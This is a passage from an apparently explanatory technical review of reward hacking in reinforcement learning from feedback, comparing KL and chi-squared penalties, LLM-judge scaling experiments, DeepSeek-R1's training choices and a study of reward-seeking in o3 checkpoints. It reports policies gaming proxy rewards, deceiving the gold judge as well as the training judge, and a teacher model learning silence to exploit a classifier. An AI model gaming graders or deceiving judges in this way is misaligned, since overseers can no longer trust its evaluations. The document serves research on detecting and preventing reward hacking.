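where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. If σ is finite, a large gain can't come at a negligible cost. The t^(−2) tail is just heavy enough to make σ infinite. A policy that spread its extra probability over errors of all sizes could gain 10 points with a chi-squared divergence of only 1, but it would need errors as large as about 10^22.

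Chi-squared divergence also indicates how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Tang and colleagues' bound multiplies the reward model's error by exactly √(1 + χ²).

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan turn this into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's responses. For single responses to a prompt, their theorem states that

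(gold gain)/σ_gold ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

With r at 0.9 and chi-squared at 1, any proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that gold reward improves. With r at 0.99, a gain above 0.14 is enough. Below these thresholds, gold reward may rise or fall. A better reward model therefore justifies a weaker penalty, and the theorem implies a coefficient of σ_proxy × √(1 − r²) on √χ². *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same objective.

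*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the optimal policy under a KL penalty with the optimal policy when a chi-squared term is added. If scores range from 0 to R, the KL-penalised optimum can make a response up to e^(R/beta) times as likely as under the reference model. With the chi-squared term added and both terms sharing a coefficient gamma, the factor is at most about 1 + R/gamma. For R = 3 and a coefficient of 0.2, these limits are 3.3 million under KL and 16 under the combined penalty.

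The three-response example shows how much this can matter. If the penalty is gamma/2 times the chi-squared divergence, with no KL term, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by (r(y) − m)/gamma, or by zero if that is negative. The constant m makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table uses the poorer reward model.

| Coefficient (beta or gamma) | Exploit probability, KL | Gold reward, KL | Exploit probability, chi-squared | Gold reward, chi-squared |
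|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.954 | −1.86 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | −2.00 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | −2.00 | 0.021 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | −2.00 | 0.201 | 0.40 |

With the KL penalty, no beta raises the gold reward above about 0.40, whereas the chi-squared penalty raises it to 0.99 and works well over a wide range of coefficients. But the example favours chi-squared, because the good answer is a thousand times as common as the exploit. If both were equally rare, the chi-squared penalty would suppress the good answer as much as the exploit.

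For long responses, a strict chi-squared penalty on the whole response would effectively rule out the tens of nats of KL divergence at which PPO policies have still been improving. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy at 20 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least 485 million.

### Chi-squared penalties on language models

The language-model test in *Correlated Proxies* used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy reward model with 70 million and a gold reward model with 8 billion. *Correlated Proxies* tested nine coefficients for each penalty, from 0.00008 to 0.8, with five random seeds. The reference policy's gold reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16.

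The median gold reward at the best coefficients was only slightly higher with the chi-squared penalty (16.94) than with KL (16.81). But the chi-squared penalty was much easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five coefficients, from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. It was also more consistent across seeds. When GPT-4o mini compared responses with the reference policy's, the best chi-squared setting won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run, while the best KL setting won between 12% and 54%. Both penalties failed when the coefficient was too small.

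Huang and colleagues tested the idea without reinforcement learning by changing the loss in DPO, which trains directly on human comparisons. They replaced the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation data and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline's. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds.

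| Coefficient | Passes through the data | Win rate with chi-squared term | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Again the best results are nearly equal, and the new method helps when the penalty is weak or training lasts too long. Comparing the methods at equal coefficients favors the new one, because its loss contains the whole KL penalty plus the chi-squared term. DPO with a beta above 0.05 might have declined less over four passes, but Huang and colleagues did not report that test. At a beta of 0.05, the chi-squared term only slowed the decline, and the win rate still fell by 8.5 percentage points.

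Their theory makes a stronger case than these experiments. In one example, n comparisons include neither of two rare responses, so the data cannot show which is good, and the fitted reward is higher for the bad one. DPO then puts most of its probability on the bad response whenever beta is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054 for n = 10,000. A moderately larger beta would prevent this, but in a more elaborate construction DPO fails at every beta. With the chi-squared term and gamma proportional to 1/√n, the loss relative to a safe, common response shrinks as 1/√n.

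Under this scaling, the size of the dataset matters much more than it does under a KL penalty. A hundredfold increase in comparisons justifies a tenfold cut in gamma, whereas under the rule of Aouad and colleagues the same increase lowers beta by only about a fifth. But Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose the best gamma from the data alone.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

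Replacing KL with another divergence does not correct the errors in the proxy reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training with a KL penalty stays in a smaller region around the reference policy but still maximises the same faulty reward. The reference policy may also be less safe than it seems.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a pretrained language model predicts what people write. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. By the usual measure of predictive accuracy, the model is within 0.01 nats of the people it imitates. A policy that copies the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the people, because it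 sometimes does what they never do.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. The two fit all data from before the event equally well. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the switching hypothesis at least 2^(−20) times the weight of the original. A policy can then pursue reward from the event onwards with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

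More training data barely helps. The KL penalty rises only as the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, and this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, would be even worse, because only actions that maximise the proxy reward could then become more likely.

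Researchers tested part of the argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, using a sentiment classifier to reward it for positive replies from the student. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped the teacher from learning or became negligible once the teacher found a rewarding strategy. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over each 256-token conversation.

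With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with this policy, and in 85% of comparisons with policies trained on a budget of 10 nats.

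Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.1 nats per token, which can make a policy look close to its reference even after a few high-KL tokens have changed everything that follows.

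The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, and the idealised imitator in the theorem is not a neural network.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, a policy's KL divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the people the reference imitates, so a KL budget also limits how far the policy can move from their behavior. However, they had no practical way to compute such a reference for a language model. The policy would also have to stop and wait for a person whenever the plausible hypotheses disagreed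 too much.

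## Language models as judges: judge size, training length and penalty varied in turn

Changing the penalty or the reference policy does not correct the proxy's errors. A more capable proxy, such as a language model used as a judge, might make fewer errors. Some judges give a grade immediately, while others write out their reasoning first. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated the 2022 scaling-law design with both kinds, varying the size of the judge, the length of training and the penalty coefficient beta one at a time.

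### The gold judge and the training judges

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored each response from 0 to 9 in whole numbers, based mainly on how closely the response followed the user's instruction. In preliminary runs, policies wrote responses designed to win high scores, so the team added a rule to the grading prompt to rate such responses as very poor.

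The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 responses that the gold judge had scored. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a procedure known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

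1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

or −1 for an invalid score. A one-point error costs only 0.01 and a three-point error 0.11. This second stage mostly fixed formatting: it cut the share of malformed judgments from between 5 and 10% to less than 1%.

The starting policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all tuned to follow instructions. Each was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. At intervals during training, the training judge and the gold judge both scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

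The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge put 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the reward was 7.4. Whole-number scores would often have tied all eight responses to a prompt, and a tie provides no reward signal for GRPO to train on.

### Judges that score without reasoning

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually reached a proxy reward of 9, the maximum, on the held-out prompts. Their gold scores rose and then fell, and every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end of training.

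Larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as larger reward models did in 2022. But even with the largest judge, which had eight times as many parameters as the smallest, the decline still came within 1,200 steps. A larger judge is therefore most useful if the developer also stops training before the decline.

To test whether a KL penalty would reduce reward hacking, Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with betas of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking, which the team considers consistent with the 2022 finding that the penalty did not measurably improve gold reward.

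The paper says that policies reached high proxy reward when beta was "larger than 0.01", but this is probably a slip for "smaller", because a stronger penalty should make high proxy reward harder to reach. If so, the penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 lowered proxy reward without protecting the gold score.

In GRPO, the penalty from a fixed beta also varies when measured in judge points. The algorithm divides the scores in each group of responses by their standard deviation, so the penalty per nat is beta times that standard deviation. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty for 40 nats of drift is 2 points if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.4 points if it is 0.1. The penalty therefore shrinks as the scores within a group become more similar.

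The sweep is good evidence that an ordinary KL penalty does not prevent reward hacking against a non-reasoning judge over a long run. It is weaker evidence about penalties in general, because it covered only one judge and one starting policy and tested no beta above 0.1. A large enough beta would keep any policy near its starting point. The team tracked gold scores by training step rather than by KL divergence, so the sweep does not test whether the penalty changes the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

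### Judges that reason

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum proxy reward, but their gold scores kept rising, fairly slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores peaked higher than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined.

Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without distillation, led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. The team also trained judges on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 tokens at low effort and 200 at medium effort, compared with 982 at high effort. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and neither matched the gold scores achieved with high effort.

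Liu and colleagues also gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric (a list of grading criteria) that the gold judge had written for each prompt. The rubrics improved the judge's agreement with the gold judge but did not prevent reward hacking. The table lists each type of judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during policy training |
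|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
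| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The team read the responses and found that the policies had earned their high gold scores by deceiving the gold judge as well as the training judge. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected from the Llama policy used the same strategy. The team tried to counter this strategy by rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times, but did not succeed.

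The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's. The same policy did much worse on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not score as high.

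Short runs can miss the late acceleration in gold scores. A developer who stopped at step 600 would have seen only slow and apparently healthy improvement. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a similar delay in one of 16 training runs. A 4-billion-parameter policy stayed at its baseline for about 400 steps, then its judged accuracy on factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95% within a few hundred more. The policy had never trained on these questions, but the judge came from the same family as the one used in training.

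### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

By the usual test, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning looked slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at 87.8 to 85.9. Yet gold scores collapsed with the first and kept rising with the second. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which for numerical scores is approximately

alpha = 1 − D_same / D_random

D_same is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and D_random is the average squared difference between scores paired at random. The table above gives alpha multiplied by 100.

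Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which makes D_random 12.5. A judge at 87.8 would typically differ from the gold judge by 1.2 points, and a judge at 85.9 by 1.3. The test set had 738 examples. A single response that the training judge scored 9 and the gold judge scored 0 would lower the result by about 0.9, so two such responses would explain nearly all of the 1.9 gap between the two judges' results.

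A more serious problem is that the test responses came from the same collection as the judges' training data, written by a range of ordinary models that had not trained against these judges. If such models produce an exploit once in 10,000 responses, a test set of 738 has a 93% chance of containing no example of it. Training a policy against the judges can then make the exploit common. Similarly, the two reward models in the three-response example were equally accurate on the reference policy's responses, which hid the difference between them.

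Three of the judges in the table had almost identical agreement, between 85.9 and 86.0, but led to three different outcomes. They differed in how much of the gold judge's full reasoning they had learned to copy. Copying more of it probably made a judge closer to the gold judge on unusual responses, including those the gold judge got wrong.

Large differences in agreement with the gold judge are more informative. In Liu and colleagues' smaller experiment with judges that compared two responses at a time, the reasoning judge made the same choice as the gold judge 94.8% of the time, and the non-reasoning judge 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed reward hacking by the gold judge's measure, but the policy trained with the reasoning judge had again learned to deceive the gold judge. This training took about six times as long because every response was compared with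 every other response in its group, and the team did not extend it to more models.

### What a model can show as the gold standard

Any experiment with a model as its gold standard has the same blind spot. The total error of the proxy has two parts:

proxy − true value = (proxy − gold) + (gold − true value)

The experiment measures only the first part. Distillation shrinks that part by teaching the training judge to reason like the gold judge, including its mistakes. If the training judge copied the gold judge perfectly, proxy and gold scores would agree at every step, and the experiment would record no reward hacking no matter how bad the responses became. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, concludes that reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge."

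Falling gold scores are therefore more trustworthy than rising ones. When gold scores fall while proxy scores rise, the policy has almost certainly exploited a flaw specific to the proxy. When both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have exploited an error that the proxy and gold models share. The declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence of overoptimization, but the benefit of larger reward models is less certain, because part of it may come from larger proxies copying the gold model's peculiarities more closely. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies able to manipulate the proxy, and by 2026 an 8-billion-parameter policy could manipulate a gold judge many times its size.

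The reasoning judges may still have been better training signals for the first several hundred steps, before gold scores accelerated. The most direct test would be to have people rate the policies from those steps.

### A panel of judges

Using several gold judges from different developers reduces dependence on any one model's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check policies trained on medical and science questions. A training judge marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The two training judges were gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had treated as the gold standard, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

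When grading responses from the starting policy, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% and 76%, respectively. To measure exploitation, the team counted the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, but which all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine: share of new credit rejected | Science: share of new credit rejected |
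|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Here a large difference in agreement did predict which judge could be used for longer before the policy got worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact steps could vary between runs.

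They also propose a stopping signal that needs no gold judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those responses are without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't help decide when to stop the runs with the weak judge.

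Even a panel's verdict depends on whether it is given the rubric. For the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original policy's responses on 78.4%. Training had made the responses more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular content, so a judge could apply it correctly and still favour a worse answer. Better judges would not correct this, just as a more accurate model of OpenAI's raters in 2019 would still have rewarded copying.

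### True answers as the gold standard

Mathematics problems with known answers remove the need for a gold judge, which can make mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. Non-reasoning models judged whether each solution's final answer was correct, without access to the true answer.

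The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The third column covers wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start, and gives the estimated share that it came to accept in steps 101 to 150. For example, if a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, that share is half.

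| Judge | Initial ranking accuracy | Share of rejections lost | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge resisted reward hacking better, which supports the 2022 result without relying on a model as the gold standard. Size was a poor predictor between families, since the three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 37% and 85% of their rejections. Initial ranking accuracy predicted the damage moderately well, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy. But the damage differed noticeably between the Qwen 3B and Llama 8B judges, which had the same initial accuracy.

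None of the judges raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. With the same training recipe, rewarding the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have prevented that gain. The smaller policy made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had other causes. However, it collapsed under the weakest judges, which did not happen when it was rewarded for correct answers.

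These runs also show roughly how far a policy could drift before it exploited each judge. With the Qwen 3B judge, the smaller policy overturned 30% of the judge's original rejections after about 17 steps, at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats. With the Qwen 7B judge, the larger policy needed about 45 steps and 13 to 16 nats to reach the same rate, although only two of its four runs recorded a comparable KL. A cap of 10 nats would have kept the larger policy below 30% but would not have stopped the smaller one from reaching it.

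## Reasoning models: why developers dropped the penalty and limited training on learned rewards

When a program can check the answer to a problem, developers can train without a judge or a reward model. Much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, uses such checkers. This training often runs for thousands of steps with a tiny KL penalty or none. Developers have limited training more tightly when the reward is learned from preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train its open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

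### Two kinds of reward in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the team trained from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. A program checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran code against test cases.

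Training took 10,400 GRPO steps with a beta of 0.001. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, so the policy generated about 5.3 million responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that gain came after step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. The team would have missed a real improvement if it had stopped after a few hundred steps, as would have been wise with most of the non-reasoning judges in the previous section.

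The team chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models during training, as Anthropic did with its assistants, would have required more computing power and complicated the pipeline.

DeepSeek-R1 itself went through two stages of supervised training and two of reinforcement learning. The second reinforcement learning stage was partly meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. No program can check these qualities, so the team trained two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. The safety model learned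 from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

This stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used the preference rewards only in the last 400. If the batch size was still 512, those 400 steps covered at most 205,000 responses, less than 4% of the number that DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated for its checker. The team warns that more steps on the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking."

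The evidence is a single graph in the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Over about 700 steps, the score from the helpfulness reward model trended upwards while the share of Codeforces programming problems that the policy solved at the first attempt fell. That share stayed between 28% and 36%, so it fell by at most 8 percentage points.

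The team blames biases in the reward model. This is plausible, but the graph can't establish it because Codeforces problems don't measure helpfulness. The policy may have lost some programming skill while learning to write more pleasing answers, even if those answers really were better. A comparison run without the helpfulness reward, or human ratings of the answers, would help distinguish the two explanations. Either one is a reason to keep this part of training short, but neither explains the figure of 400.

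### Why a checker tolerates more drift

Tang and colleagues' bound on the gap between proxy and gold reward explains the difference. A reward model always has some error, which drift can magnify. If a checker is right about every response, its error is zero and so is the bound, however far the policy moves. A program that compares final answers returns the same result however unusual the working is, while a reward model has to extrapolate to working unlike what it was trained on.

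Real checkers have loopholes, such as incomplete test cases, which the next section covers. But when a checker is sound, the KL penalty has little reward hacking to prevent and still has drawbacks.

In principle, a policy can learn to solve a problem every time with little drift from the reference policy. If the reference policy solves the problem with probability p, the minimum drift is log(1/p) nats, which the policy reaches by dropping the wrong responses and keeping the right ones in their original proportions. That is 1.9 nats for a problem the reference policy solves 15.6% of the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

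In practice, training changes much more than the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became far longer, with more checking and backtracking. If the policy has drifted by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the total over a 5,000-token response is 100 nats. Even a beta of 0.001 then subtracts 0.1 from the reward, compared with the 1 point earned by a correct answer. The Nature supplement describes this problem for the usual PPO penalty, which adds up over the response and so may discourage long reasoning.

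The team also explains in the supplement why it replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. A policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and the team wanted to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable. Gao and colleagues found that, in training without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the same held here, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's KL divergence from its starting point after 26 stretches of 400 steps would be 26², or 676, times its divergence after one. Because the penalty only measured divergence within the current stretch, it could slow the policy down but didn't limit how far it moved in total.

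### Developers who removed the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, has no KL term in its objective. The reward depends on whether the response matches the known answer, and PPO-style clipping is the main remaining limit on each update. The system also skips questions that the policy always or never answers correctly, because they give no signal about which responses to reinforce. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, adopted these changes, including the removal of the penalty.

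Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of two open-weight models, GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3, also dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They attribute the trend to complaints that the penalty slows training and that it may not improve the result, citing Gao and colleagues for the second. They warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

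Developers continued to drop the penalty in 2026. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement" and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also took part in TMax, which trained agents to work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made TMax's training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set beta to zero.

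Models trained without the KL penalty don't always keep drifting further from the reference model. In one run Lambert shows, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million episodes with the penalty coefficient, beta, set to zero. The reward from the checker climbed throughout, while KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

These decisions are weaker evidence about reward hacking than they may seem, because developers justified them by faster training and higher reward, mostly on tasks where the reward is accurate. A penalty that lowers proxy reward is a drawback when the proxy is an accurate checker, but it may be what the developer needs when the proxy is a poor reward model. TMax measured a trade-off between reward and training stability, but not one involving reward hacking.

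Developers of agents now worry more about drift between the model that generates responses and the model being trained. The two usually run in separate programs, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. An agent may also begin a long task under one version of the policy and finish it under a later one. In both cases, the update uses samples that the current policy would have produced at different rates. In TMax, instability did not appear in tasks of fewer than 5 turns and grew beyond 10. Recent recipes therefore exclude tokens from the update if their probabilities differ too much between the generating and training models. Like PPO's clipping, this limits each update without tying the policy to its starting point.

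### Why beta values are hard to compare

DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's 2022 assistants both used a beta of 0.001, but the two values aren't directly comparable because the rewards were on different scales. Anthropic's scores were on the Bradley-Terry scale, whereas DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of responses. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage (its reward after rescaling) is 3.9. If eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1, so the same penalty is almost four times as strong relative to the reward for a correct answer. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and only the penalty changes the policy.

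The penalty's effect also depends on whether it uses the total KL divergence of a response or the average per token. For example, the 5,000-token response described above drifts by 0.02 nats per token. Two systems could both subtract the penalty from a reward of 1 for a good response, one using the total and the other the average.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| KL used in the penalty | Average per token: 0.02 nats | Total: 100 nats |
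| Penalty | 0.001 | 0.1 |

System A's beta is 50 times as large as the other system's, but its penalty is only one hundredth as large. With these betas, system A's penalty is weaker for any response longer than 50 tokens. If system A also gave 10 points for a good response instead of 1, its penalty relative to the reward would be one thousandth of the other system's.

Many systems average the whole loss over tokens. This shrinks the reward's contribution as well as the penalty's, so it doesn't divide beta by the length of the response.

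Systems also differ in whether the penalty goes into the reward or directly into the loss. PPO systems usually subtract it from the reward, which discourages tokens that lead to a lot of drift later in the response. In GRPO, as DeepSeek used it, the penalty is a separate term in the loss. Applied token by token, this term acts on each token's own probability and doesn't account for the drift that follows.

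In the loss, the choice of estimator matters too. The usual estimate of KL from sampled responses, log(π/π₀), is known as k1. DeepSeek used another, k3:

k3 = π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

Both estimators average to the true KL divergence, because π₀/π averages 1 over the policy's own samples. The k3 estimator is popular because it is never negative and usually less noisy. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimator's average is right.

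Putting k1 into the loss has no effect on average. Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages zero over the policy's samples because the probabilities always sum to 1. Differentiating k3 gives

∇k3 = (1 − π₀/π) × ∇log π

whereas subtracting k1 from the reward multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π₀), which is the correct gradient for the penalty. The table compares the two multipliers. A positive number pushes a sampled response's probability down, and a negative one pushes it up.

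| Probability relative to the reference policy | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | −6.9 | −999 |
| One tenth | −2.3 | −9 |
| The same | 0 | 0 |
| Twice | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 times | 9.2 | 1.00 |

With k3 in the loss, the push against a newly favoured response never exceeds beta, however much more likely the response has become. The push to restore responses that the policy has nearly abandoned is very strong, but the policy seldom samples them. On average, the gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π) rather than KL(π ‖ π₀). Because exploits are usually new behaviour, this penalty is poor at preventing them, though it is good at preserving what the reference policy used to do.

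The three-response example gives an idea of the size of the effect. To maximise E[r] − beta × KL(π₀ ‖ π), the optimal policy gives each response the probability

π(y) = beta × π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the poorer reward model and a beta of 0.5, the exploit's probability is 83% and the gold reward is −1.63. The ordinary penalty with the same beta kept the exploit at 2.4% and the gold reward at 0.39. Gold reward turns negative once beta falls below about 2.7, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary penalty, so a developer would need a beta about eight times as large for the same protection.

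By this arithmetic, DeepSeek's penalty could hardly have prevented reward hacking. It pushed against a new behaviour with a weight of at most 0.001, while advantages were around 1. Clipping was also loose in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, where it removed the incentive to raise a probability only after that probability had risen to eleven times its value at sampling. Most of the protection must have come from the checker and the 400-step limit on the preference reward.

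### What longer training does to the policy

An accurate checker keeps the proxy reward in line with what the developer wants during training, but the policy may still learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. This tendency would be invisible as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for it in checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

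They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests in its code is hacking even if it never represents the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well under a good grader.

To measure the tendency, the team fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature f while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

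grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for one that sides with the other authority. The team trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

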